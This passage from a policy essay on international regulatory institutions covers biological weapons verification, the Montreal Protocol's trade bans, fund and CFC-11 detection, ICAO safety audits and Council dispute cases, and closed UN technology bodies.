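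The difficulty of monitoring biology justifies some of the BWC's gaps better than others. The chemical inspectors' largest achievement was watching eight states destroy thousands of tonnes of munitions, and few if any BWC members would have had comparable stockpiles to destroy. Routine laboratory visits would have helped, mainly by making cover stories harder to maintain, but perhaps not enough to justify a long fight with the drug industry.

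The biological ban's lack of a standing team to investigate specific accusations is much harder to excuse than its lack of routine inspections. The UN Secretary-General can send a team to examine an alleged attack with either kind of weapon, and one such team confirmed that sarin was used at Ghouta. These teams rely on borrowed experts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons supplied many of those who went to Syria, but biological weapons have no equivalent organization. A standing team of a few dozen specialists would avoid the problem of routine inspection because it would go only where somebody had made an accusation or people had fallen ill. With Ukraine's consent, it could have visited the laboratories that Russia complained about in 2022 and either found evidence for the charge or made it much harder to repeat.

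## The Montreal Protocol: trade restrictions, a fund and a small secretariat

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has no inspectors, and its permanent office in Nairobi employs only about twenty people. That is well below the fifty staff associated with long survival in Debre and Dijkstra's data. The treaty's 198 parties have nevertheless phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, the Ozone Secretariat reported after their November 2026 meeting.

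The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam, would drift up and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, but it committed them to little beyond research. Two months later British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

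### Limits that tighten without a new treaty

The 1987 text (FCDO, 1990) limits both production and consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. Each tonne counts in proportion to the damage the chemical does to ozone. A country that consumed 100 tonnes of CFC-12, rated 1.0, and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, rated 0.8, had a total of 140 units and could begin by replacing whichever chemical was easier to replace.

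The first limits were modest, and chlorine in the atmosphere would have kept rising under them. Industrialized countries had to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s, and developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person got ten more years to comply. In 1990 the parties decided to end CFC use in industrialized countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

They could move so fast because the treaty allows "adjustments". The parties can change the schedule for any chemical the treaty already covers by a decision at their annual meeting. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limit binds every party six months after the UN notifies them, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the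 states that ratify it.

In practice the parties have always agreed on adjustments by consensus, so nobody has been outvoted. The possibility of a vote probably still matters, because a lone objector knows that the others can go ahead. In the working group on biological weapons, by contrast, one objector can block any decision.

The treaty also requires expert panels to report at least every four years. One covers the atmosphere, another the effects of ozone loss, and a third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, covers substitutes. That panel relies on committees of engineers, many from companies that make or use the chemicals, to judge whether a substitute would work in a given kind of refrigerator or fire extinguisher, and at what cost. In 1989 the experts judged that industry could give up nearly all CFCs by 2000, and the next year the parties adopted that date. Where the experts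 found no substitute, as with some asthma inhalers, the parties granted exemptions. Company engineers have an interest in what their committee concludes, but rivals on the same committee may profit from a different conclusion.

### Why joining pays more as others join

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required each party to ban imports of the main CFCs from any state outside the treaty from 1 January 1990, and later paragraphs extended the ban to other chemicals. The parties also banned exports to those states and imports of products such as refrigerators that contained CFCs. A state that has not joined is exempt if it can show that it keeps to the limits.

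The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this rule changed each state's incentive to join. A made-up example with ten identical countries shows how. Giving up CFCs costs a country 4 and brings each of the ten, itself included, a gain of 1 from the healthier ozone layer. If all ten give them up, each is 6 better off. But whatever the others do, a country is 3 better off staying out, because joining costs it 4 and brings it only 1.

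Now suppose that members and outsiders stop trading with each other, and that a country loses 1 for each trading partner it gives up. If *k* other countries have joined, an outsider gains *k* from their cuts and loses *k* in trade, for a total of 0. A country that joins gets *k* + 1 − 4 and loses 9 − *k* in trade with the countries still outside, for a total of 2*k* − 12.

| Other countries that have joined | No trade ban: stay out | No trade ban: join | Trade ban: stay out | Trade ban: join |
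|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −12 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

With the ban, each additional member raises the advantage of joining over staying out by 2. Once seven others have joined, joining is the better choice, and no state in a full treaty wants to leave. *Earth stewardship*, a review of environmental policy that draws on Barrett, describes this as turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, where each state wants to take part as long as most others do.

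The ban also makes going first very unattractive. The Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only once eleven states with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. In the example, no founder would ever lose by joining if the threshold were eight.

Members had little reason to hesitate over the ban, because it protected many of their firms from cheap goods made by rivals that still used CFCs. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that the ban also stopped factories from moving to countries outside the treaty and selling back into the markets they had left. As membership grew, enforcing the ban cost members less, because there were fewer outsiders to stop trading with.

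The history fits the argument but doesn't prove it. South Korea expanded its CFC production after 1987, partly for export, and joined in 1992 when it faced exclusion from its main markets. Taiwan cannot join because the UN does not recognize it as a state. It has no vote and receives no aid under the treaty, yet it followed the limits to protect its exports. Most other late joiners had at least two reasons to join, because the parties agreed to fund developing countries in the same year that the import ban began.

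The large 2022 study of treaty effects found that, outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. The Montreal Protocol's most distinctive penalty, its trade restrictions, falls on states that never joined and so broke no promise. In *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, Barrett and co-authors recommend the same method for climate policy. They propose replacing general pledges with treaties for single industries, which trade rules can enforce.

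### The Multilateral Fund and the non-compliance procedure

China and India stayed out at first. They had caused little of the damage, their CFC industries were growing, and they expected to have to buy substitutes from the companies that had sold the CFCs. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, to which industrialized countries contribute. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

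The Fund pays the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory needs $2 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, and would have spent $500,000 on replacements anyway, the Fund can pay up to $1.5 million. Seven developing and seven industrialized countries sit on its committee, so neither side can outvote the other. Under its larger agreements, the Fund pays in instalments and holds back the next one until an independent check confirms that national consumption has fallen. This gives the treaty a form of verification that most recipients readily accept because they are being paid.

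In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which $335 million is unspent money carried over. The technology panel had estimated the need at $1.23–1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), and the parties had agreed on $965 million for the previous three years. The large carry-over suggests that projects are moving slowly for reasons other than money. Even so, the new contributions are less than a third of the panel's lowest estimate.

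A committee of ten parties handles cases of non-compliance. The state concerned, another party or the Secretariat can start a case. The committee usually recommends a plan with yearly targets and help to meet them. If that fails, the parties can suspend the state's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the chemicals, which would put it in the same position as a state outside the treaty.

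Russia tested the procedure in 1995, when it announced that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The parties made international aid depend on regular reports and restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, over its objections. Donors then paid to close the factories, and production ended in 2000. Russia was almost five years late, but it had openly asked for more time, and a harsher penalty would probably have encouraged it to conceal the problem.

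### The ozone layer and the Kigali Amendment

Ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* from the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency. These dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment. NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, helps produce the full 2026 assessment, which is due at the end of the year according to its *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

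The size of the hole in a single year is a poor measure of progress because it also depends on the weather. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was worse, which NOAA (2026) attributes to weather. The quantity of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere is a better measure. Since about 2000, it has fallen roughly a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared.

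In 2009 a NASA-led team simulated a world without the treaty, with production of ozone-depleting chemicals growing by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of global ozone would have been gone by 2065. The simulation probably overstates the treaty's effect, since the United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and would have gone further alone. But much slower growth would still have done great damage.

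One remaining gap in the rules is that the limits exempt chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, on the assumption that only 0.5% escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that more than this escapes, and that the extra emissions are delaying recovery.

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 the parties agreed to cut HFCs too, in the Kigali Amendment. Industrialized countries must cut by 85% by 2036, and most developing countries by 80% by 2045. A smaller group, including India and several Gulf states, has until 2047 to cut by 85%.

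The amendment took effect in 2019. By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Almost all parties met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Secretariat projects that the cuts will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

The Kigali Amendment doesn't fit easily with the view that trade bans drive membership. Its ban on trade in HFCs with states that haven't ratified begins only in 2033, so most governments joined well before it could restrict their trade. Some may have joined in anticipation of the ban. Others wanted money from the Fund, which has approved first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries, or had companies with new refrigerants to sell.

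### CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas with no natural source that manufacturers used to blow insulating foam. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys about 1.7% of it a year, so with no emissions its concentration would fall at that rate. Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by only 0.85% a year, because old foam in buildings and refrigerators was still leaking. Then the decline slowed to about 0.4% a year, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

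*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) estimated that emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 tonnes from 2014 to 2016, a rise of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, or about 25%. Changes in air circulation might explain up to half of the rise, but not all of it, because the gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by half, which pointed to a new source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall together with industrial gases from eastern Asia. Leaks from old foam were an unlikely explanation, since the share escaping each year would have had to double in fifteen years. The remaining explanation was unreported new production.

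A second team used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to eastern China to detect individual plumes. The scientists used weather models to work out where each plume had come from (Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*). *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) put the increase from eastern China at 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000, or at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Most of it came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The team could not locate the source of the rest of the global rise, because large parts of the world have no suitable station.

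In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam makers in ten Chinese provinces admitted to using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants. Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes to 52,000 between 2018 and 2019, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the fall, according to NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)*. The rest of the fall probably occurred in places that no station covers.

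Production of CFC-11 may have begun to fall in 2017, before the 2018 paper was published. Making CFC-11 also releases two other gases, and emissions of both from eastern China dropped one to two years before those of CFC-11. The exposure of illegal production and the arrests that followed probably still sped up the decline and made a revival less likely.

The treaty's reporting system would not have caught this, because it relies on figures from governments and those figures showed nothing wrong. The scientists needed no permission from China, since they were measuring air over other countries, and no party could vote to end their work, as Russia did with the investigators in Syria. Outside verification also has limits. The scientists took about five years to raise the alarm, and they could identify a province but not a factory. Their measurements cover only gas that has escaped, while much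 of the illegal CFC-11 is still inside foam and will leak for decades. The parties never formally found China in breach.

The method also depends on research budgets that the treaty does not control. In September 2026 WMO warned that it was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery as the monitoring network shrank, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Two months later the parties discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but failed to agree. They also faced another gap between reported and observed emissions, this time of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, and settled for encouraging countries to share data voluntarily. After the CFC-11 case, *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports an unexpected increase in emissions of another ozone-depleting substance, a foam-blowing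 chemical that the parties are supposed to be phasing out.

### Was it an easy case?

Sceptics say the ozone treaty succeeded because the problem was easy. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists a harm that everybody understood, agreement among scientists, reasonable substitutes, and benefits so large that some influential states would have gained by acting alone. The American government estimated that the cuts would cost about $21 billion up to 2075, and that the United States would gain about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone and $3.6 trillion under the treaty. The payoffs in the ten-country example therefore don't fit the United States, the biggest consumer, which had good reason to go first. Production was also concentrated. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and it publicly backed international limits in 1986.

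Much of this is true, but some of what made the problem easy came after the treaty or because of it. In September 1987 scientists had not yet established what was causing the Antarctic hole, and the negotiators deliberately left it out of their reasoning. Substitutes for many uses did not yet exist. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if there was a market, which the treaty's limits then created. Electronics firms had called CFC-113 essential for cleaning circuit boards, but within a few years they found that they could often use water or skip the cleaning.

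As with the tanker rules, the best test is a comparison within one treaty, here between CFCs and methyl bromide, which was harder to replace. Farmers used it to kill pests in soil, and the substitutes were worse or more expensive. Industrialized countries were due to give it up by 2005, but the United States obtained exemptions for strawberries and other crops for more than a decade. Use still fell, and the exemptions shrank almost to nothing. Cheap substitutes explain much of the speed of the CFC phase-out, as the sceptics argue, but not why countries with no substitute industry of their own joined, or why methyl bromide use fell at all.

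### Where the staff are

The small office in Nairobi collects each country's yearly figures, prepares meetings and passes possible violations to the compliance committee. Other bodies do most of the remaining work. The Fund has a separate secretariat in Montreal, and four agencies, including the World Bank, carry out its projects. The Fund also pays for a small ozone office in well over a hundred developing countries, usually inside the environment ministry, where an official knows the importers and follows up on the data. In 1997, after smuggling became common, the parties added a licensing system for imports and exports of the chemicals, which customs officers enforce. Several hundred outside experts write the assessments.

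Because the work is spread this way, the treaty has needed little from its central staff except accuracy and good organization. For the same reason, the twenty staff cannot make up for cuts to the Fund or to the laboratories that measure the air.

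## The International Civil Aviation Organization: safety audits and disputes between states

Aviation regulators also use market access as a penalty. The ozone treaty's trade ban hit states that had not joined, but almost every state belongs to the aviation treaty, so regulators penalize members that supervise their airlines badly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets safety standards and audits governments against them, but it can't ground an aircraft or close a route. Its governing Council can act as a tribunal when one member accuses another of breaking the treaty.

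### How a standard gets its force

Governments signed the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, in December 1944. It lets ICAO's Council adopt technical standards, on matters from pilot licences to runways, by a two-thirds vote. A new standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object, so no parliament has to approve it. Article 38 still lets a government keep a different rule if it finds the standard impractical, provided it tells ICAO about the difference.

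Each government then certifies its own pilots, aircraft and airlines. Other members must accept those certificates if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards, and may refuse them otherwise. Most of the standards' force comes from this right of refusal, because an airline whose certificate other countries reject can fly only domestic routes.

The arrangement works only if governments know how their rules compare with ICAO's standards, but their reports of differences are unreliable. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that just over 60% of audited states had an effective system for telling ICAO about differences. About 80% had trouble identifying significant differences and publishing them for pilots. A state that reports no differences may be following every standard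 or may never have checked.

### Compulsory audits since 1999

In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded by checking whether foreign governments, rather than individual airlines, met ICAO's standards. It began with visits to 12 countries, according to an FAA order on the programme.

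ICAO started its own audits in the mid-1990s, at first only for states that asked. According to the aviation journalist Warwick, some 85 states had requested an audit and 70 had received one when members decided to make audits compulsory. More than half of the membership had not been audited, and governments with the weakest regulators had the least reason to volunteer. Compulsory audits began on 1 January 1999. *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* explains that every state had to sign the same agreement without changes, so none could negotiate an easier audit.

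The auditors examine the government's safety regulator, using a standard list of questions (790 of them in the edition that applied from 2022 to 2024). The score is simple:

score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state that builds no aircraft skips the questions on aircraft design. If 700 questions apply to it and it satisfies the auditors on 480, it scores 68.6%, almost exactly the world average at the end of 2024. Every question counts equally, so a missing paragraph in a regulation lowers the score as much as a missing inspection programme. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety.

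The questions fall under eight elements of a working regulator. The table gives ICAO's average scores for the 159 states with data.

| Element | 2014 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| The regulator's organization and funding | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| Guidance and tools for staff | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
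| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

Scores on the first five elements, which concern setting up a regulator, rose by an average of 9.6 points, while scores on the last three, which concern using it, rose by only 3.7. Governments under audit have written rules and trained staff faster than they have learned to make airlines fix their problems. Nearly half of states still lack a full programme for checking that airlines comply with the terms of their certificates.

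ICAO sees its repeat audits as evidence that auditing works. Scores rose in 50 cases, by about 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by about 15, for an average gain of 4.9 points. But ICAO chooses which states to audit partly based on earlier poor results, and a state that scored badly through bad luck will tend to do better next time even if nothing has changed. The lower scores in 44% of repeat audits also suggest that governments don't always maintain the safety systems they build.

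The programme is small for its task. ICAO has audited 187 states, but only 159 have had any visit or check under the current system. The other 28 have published scores that are more than a decade old. The programme had 114 qualified auditors at the end of 2024, many of them on loan from governments. ICAO's *Insight* (2026), the programme's newsletter, reports only 20 audits and similar activities in 2025, and seven postponements. Auditors recorded 2,862 new findings that year and closed 985. The newsletter quotes Serkan Simitcioglu, who runs the programme, on the need to explore time limits for old results. ICAO's *Strengthen States’ safety oversight capabilities* set a target score of 75% for every state by 2022 and 85% by 2026, but the average was still below 70% at the end of 2024.

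### Publishing the results

Anyone can look up a state's score on ICAO's website and compare it with the world average, and all member governments can see the detailed findings. ICAO also publishes the names of states with a "significant safety concern", a label it uses when a state lets a licence or certificate holder keep operating although the minimum requirements are not met, which creates an immediate risk to international aviation. The label is a judgment of the regulator and doesn't necessarily mean that a particular airline or airport is unsafe.

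In early 2015 ICAO's auditors found that Thailand's regulator had been issuing airline certificates without adequate checks. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, ICAO published its concern that June, and the FAA lowered the country's safety rating in December. Thailand replaced its regulator with a new agency and re-examined the airlines that flew abroad. ICAO withdrew the concern in October 2017, but the FAA didn't restore Thailand's rating until 2025. This is among the clearest changes in government behaviour that an audit has produced, and the foreign restrictions probably did much to speed it up.

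In August 2026, Zimbabwe resolved a concern about its air navigation services, according to ATC News' *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (2026).

### American and European restrictions

The FAA has published its assessments of foreign regulators since 1994. It puts a country in Category 1 if the country meets ICAO's standards for safety oversight and in Category 2 if it doesn't. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones.

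In May 2019 the FAA (2019) downgraded Costa Rica, which had been in Category 1 since 1996. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA had assessed the country in October 2018 and discussed the results with officials in February. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists Costa Rica in Category 1 again as of April 2025, with Bangladesh and a group of eastern Caribbean states in Category 2. India regained Category 1 more quickly. The FAA downgraded it in January 2014 after finding, among other things, that it had too few full-time inspectors. India created 75 inspector posts and was back in Category 1 in April 2015.

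The European Union bans airlines outright, either individually or by country. Passport News' *Partially Closed Skies* (2026) counts 154 banned airlines in June 2026, down from 169 a year earlier. That month's update lifted the ban on all Kyrgyz airlines in recognition of 20 years of progress in safety oversight, as The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* reported. That is much longer than India's fifteen months, and a government has less reason to hurry if its airlines have few European passengers to lose.

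ICAO supplies the safety standards, and the FAA and the EU supply the penalty for failing to meet them. Because other countries have already accepted ICAO's standards, an FAA downgrade is harder to dismiss as protectionism. Some proposals for AI would copy this arrangement by certifying countries' AI rules. The main weakness of the aviation system is that small countries have little power to enforce the standards. A small African state that barred American airlines because it distrusted the FAA would hurt itself far more than the United States. The FAA also assesses only countries whose airlines fly to the United States or sell seats jointly with American carriers, so it has no leverage over the rest.

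### Do audits prevent accidents?

The evidence that audits make flying safer comes mainly from ICAO. One ICAO report, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, found that audit scores "correlate with accident rates". An earlier ICAO analysis, described by the Flight Safety Foundation (2007), linked regional accident rates to weak licensing, surveillance and follow-up. At that time, 68% of audited states had no formal programme for monitoring their airlines.

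Audit results and accident rates would probably be correlated even if the audits achieved nothing, because richer countries with competent governments tend to have good regulators as well as newer aircraft, better radar and longer runways. Accident rates also vary for reasons unrelated to oversight. In 2012, according to figures from the Flight Safety Foundation, Northern America had 2.8 accidents per million departures, Asia had 2.7 and Oceania had none. Those figures are not evidence that American and Canadian regulators were worse than Asian ones.

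ICAO's audit report instead compares the actual number of fatal accidents since 1975 with the number that would have occurred if the accident rate had stayed at its 1975–1999 low. The actual number has fallen while traffic has grown. ICAO credits the audits together with better technology and other measures, and doesn't try to separate their effects. The comparison can't show what the audits added, because the gain includes the effect of every improvement in aircraft and training since 1999.

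Accidents are too rare for one country's record to show whether an audit worked. Suppose a country has 50,000 departures a year and 2.7 accidents per million departures. It can expect 1.35 accidents in ten years, with a 26% chance of having none. If an audit halved the risk, the chance of a decade without accidents would rise to 51%. Either a clean record or a single accident would therefore be weak evidence about whether the audit had helped. The case for the audits rests on the changes they produce in regulators, which researchers can observe, and on the reasonable belief that airlines fly more safely when they are inspected.

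### The Council as a tribunal

Under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, if members disagree about what the treaty means or how it applies and can't settle the matter by negotiation, any state involved can ask the Council to decide. The parties to the dispute can't vote. The loser can appeal to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, or to arbitrators. Opinio Juris' *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction* (2025) explains that under Article 86 the court may reverse the Council's decision, and its judgment is final. In most cases an appeal suspends the Council's decision until the court has ruled. A state that defies a final decision can lose its vote in ICAO, and other members must close their airspace to an airline that defies one.

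The Council grew from 36 member states to 40 in 2026. Governments had agreed to the enlargement in 2016, but it needed 128 ratifications, and Ecuador provided the last one on 12 June 2026, according to ICAO. RT's *Россия рассчитывает на повышение эффективности Совета ИКАО после расширения* (2026) reports that members elected Indonesia, Oman, Türkiye and Ethiopia to the new seats in November. Because a decision needs a majority of the whole Council, a state bringing a case now needs 21 votes instead of 19, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

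The ICAO Council hears disputes between states, but its members are diplomats who take instructions from their governments, so it isn't independent in the way a court is. Governments have brought it about ten complaints since the Chicago Convention took effect in 1947.

| Filed | Complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | India against Pakistan, over flights to Afghanistan | Settled in 1953 |
| 1967 | Britain against Spain, over airspace near Gibraltar | Postponed indefinitely in 1969 |
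| 1971 | Pakistan against India, over an airspace closure | Settled in 1976 |
| 1996 | Cuba against the United States, over an airspace closure | Settled in 1998 |
| 2000 | United States against 15 EU states, over aircraft noise rules | Settled by 2003 |
| 2016 | Brazil against the United States, over a mid-air collision | No ruling on the merits by May 2025 |
| 2017 | Qatar against its neighbours, over airspace closures (two complaints) | Ended after a political deal in 2021 |
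| 2022 | Australia and the Netherlands against Russia, over Flight MH17 | Ruling against Russia in 2025, under appeal |
| 2024 | Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain against Iran, over Flight PS752 | Iran appealed on jurisdiction in 2025 |

### India, Pakistan and Qatar

On 30 January 1971 hijackers forced an Indian airliner to land in Lahore, where they later burned it. India blamed Pakistan and closed its airspace to Pakistani aircraft. West and East Pakistan lay on opposite sides of India, so flights between them had to take a much longer route as Pakistan slid into civil war. Pakistan complained to the ICAO Council. India replied that the Council had no jurisdiction because the Chicago Convention no longer applied between the two countries.

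The Council rejected this argument and India appealed. In August 1972 the court ruled by 14 votes to 2 that the Council could hear the case. It reasoned that a state can't escape a dispute clause by declaring that the treaty has lapsed, because such clauses would then be worthless. By that time East Pakistan had become Bangladesh. The Council never decided whether the closure was legal, and flights resumed in 1976 after the two governments reached their own agreement.

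In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, accusing Qatar of supporting terrorism. Qatar, almost surrounded by their airspace, filed two complaints with the ICAO Council that October. The four states argued that the real dispute was about terrorism, which an aviation body has no authority to judge. The Council rejected this argument in June 2018, and the four states appealed.

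The International Court of Justice dismissed both appeals on 14 July 2020, one of them in *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article II* (2020). It held that a dispute about airspace remains an aviation dispute even if it is part of a larger quarrel. The opposite ruling would have made Article 84 useless for most airspace closures, since governments rarely close their airspace over purely technical disagreements. The court also observed that future appeals would be easier to judge if the Council gave reasons for its decisions.

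Qatar needed two years and nine months just to establish that the Council could hear its case. The blockade ended in January 2021 through a political deal among the Gulf states, before the Council ruled on whether the blockade was legal. ICAO's technical work helped Qatar sooner. Within about two months of the start of the blockade, governments had used the organization to agree on emergency routes over international waters in the Gulf.

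### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Investigators traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade, but Russia has always denied responsibility. It withdrew from talks with Australia and the Netherlands in 2020, and the two countries went to ICAO in 2022, according to Focus Malaysia's *UN Aviation Council holds Russia responsible for MH17 tragedy, urges reparations*. Their complaint relied on Article 3 bis, which bans the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Governments added it to the convention after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

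On 12 May 2025 the Council found that Russia had failed to meet its obligations, its first ruling on the merits of a dispute between members (ICAO, 2025). Australia and the Netherlands then wanted the Council to order Russia to negotiate over reparations (Reuters, 2025).

Russia appealed in September 2025 "on all grounds", its foreign ministry said (AP, 2025). Its main argument concerns Article 89, which preserves states' freedom of action in war. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Russia claims that the convention doesn't apply during armed conflict, so the Council had no jurisdiction. Russia also disputes the evidence and the standard of proof.

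The Article 89 argument has some basis in the text, which contains no exception for attacks on airliners. But on Russia's reading, the ban on shooting down civil aircraft would stop applying where they are most likely to be shot at. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Russia's position that it was not fighting in Ukraine in 2014. The court has not yet ruled.

The ruling hasn't changed Russia's conduct so far. Russia has paid no reparations and calls the decision political. Even if Russia lost its appeal, the convention's penalties would add little, because Russia already failed to win re-election to the Council in 2022, after invading Ukraine, and European and North American governments have barred its airlines from their airspace since that year. An official finding of responsibility still has value for the victims' families.

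The complaint against Iran concerns a Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. Iran's *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2025) challenges a Council decision of 17 March 2025. Like Qatar's neighbours and India in earlier cases, Iran appealed before the Council ruled on the merits, which delays the case even if the appeal fails.

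### What the procedure achieves

Only one of about ten complaints has led to a ruling on the merits, but the procedure can still work by pushing two governments towards a settlement. The dispute over aircraft noise is the best example. In 1999 the EU moved to restrict older aircraft fitted with mufflers known as hush kits, most of them American. The United States complained to the Council in 2000. The next year ICAO's members agreed on a common approach to airport noise. The EU replaced its rule in 2002, and the United States dropped the case. Unlike a court, ICAO could write a new rule as well as judge the complaint under the old ones.

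The Cuban and early Indian complaints also ended in settlements within two years. Both disputes concerned practical matters, and both sides stood to gain from an agreement. It is hard to say whether the states would have settled without the Council. Where an airspace closure was part of a larger conflict, as in 1971 and 2017, it lasted until political relations improved.

WTO members have brought more than 600 disputes since 1995, far more than ICAO has handled, but the United States has disabled the appeals stage. A WTO panel's ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, votes against it. The losing side could first appeal to a standing Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom heard each case. Appointing a judge required consensus, and from 2017 the United States blocked every appointment, complaining that the judges exceeded their powers and missed deadlines. By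 11 December 2019 only one judge was left. A government that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that can't hear the case. The EU, China and others agreed in 2020 to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has stayed out.

No single state could disable ICAO's tribunal in this way. The tribunal is the ICAO Council, which is permanent because it has other work to do, and members elect it by vote every three years. The drawback is that diplomats decide the cases. WTO judges were more independent of governments, which made their rulings more useful but also gave a powerful member a reason to get rid of them.

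Governments rarely use formal complaints under other technical treaties either. No state has used its right to request a challenge inspection for chemical weapons, and parties to the ozone treaty have never used its arbitration clause, though they regularly send cases to its non-compliance committee. Reluctance to accuse a partner in public may also help explain why the large 2022 study found no benefit from complaint procedures outside trade and finance. Audits don't require one government to accuse another, because ICAO audits every member state. ICAO (2025) reports that it had completed more than 1,000 audits and related activities by the audit programme's 25th anniversary.

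## Three UN-linked technology bodies that closed

The Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, a computing organization in Rome that UNESCO helped found, closed in 1988. In 1992 the UN abolished two of its own offices, the Centre for Science and Technology for Development and the Centre on Transnational Corporations. All three worked mainly for developing countries, which by the 1970s had most of the votes in the UN but little of the money or technology.

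In 1974 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions calling for a New International Economic Order, despite the reservations of several Western governments. The campaign for this order aimed to shift wealth, technology and control over foreign companies towards poorer countries. All three bodies became associated with the campaign to some degree, and by the late 1980s even many developing countries had lost interest in it.

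### A shared computer that arrived too late

In 1946, French delegates to UNESCO's preparatory commission proposed an international computing laboratory. This made sense when one computer filled a room. Passman (2004), who later directed UNESCO's work on scientific research, recalls that around 1950 informed people thought the world might need only a handful of computers. Governments adopted a convention for an International Computation Centre in 1951.

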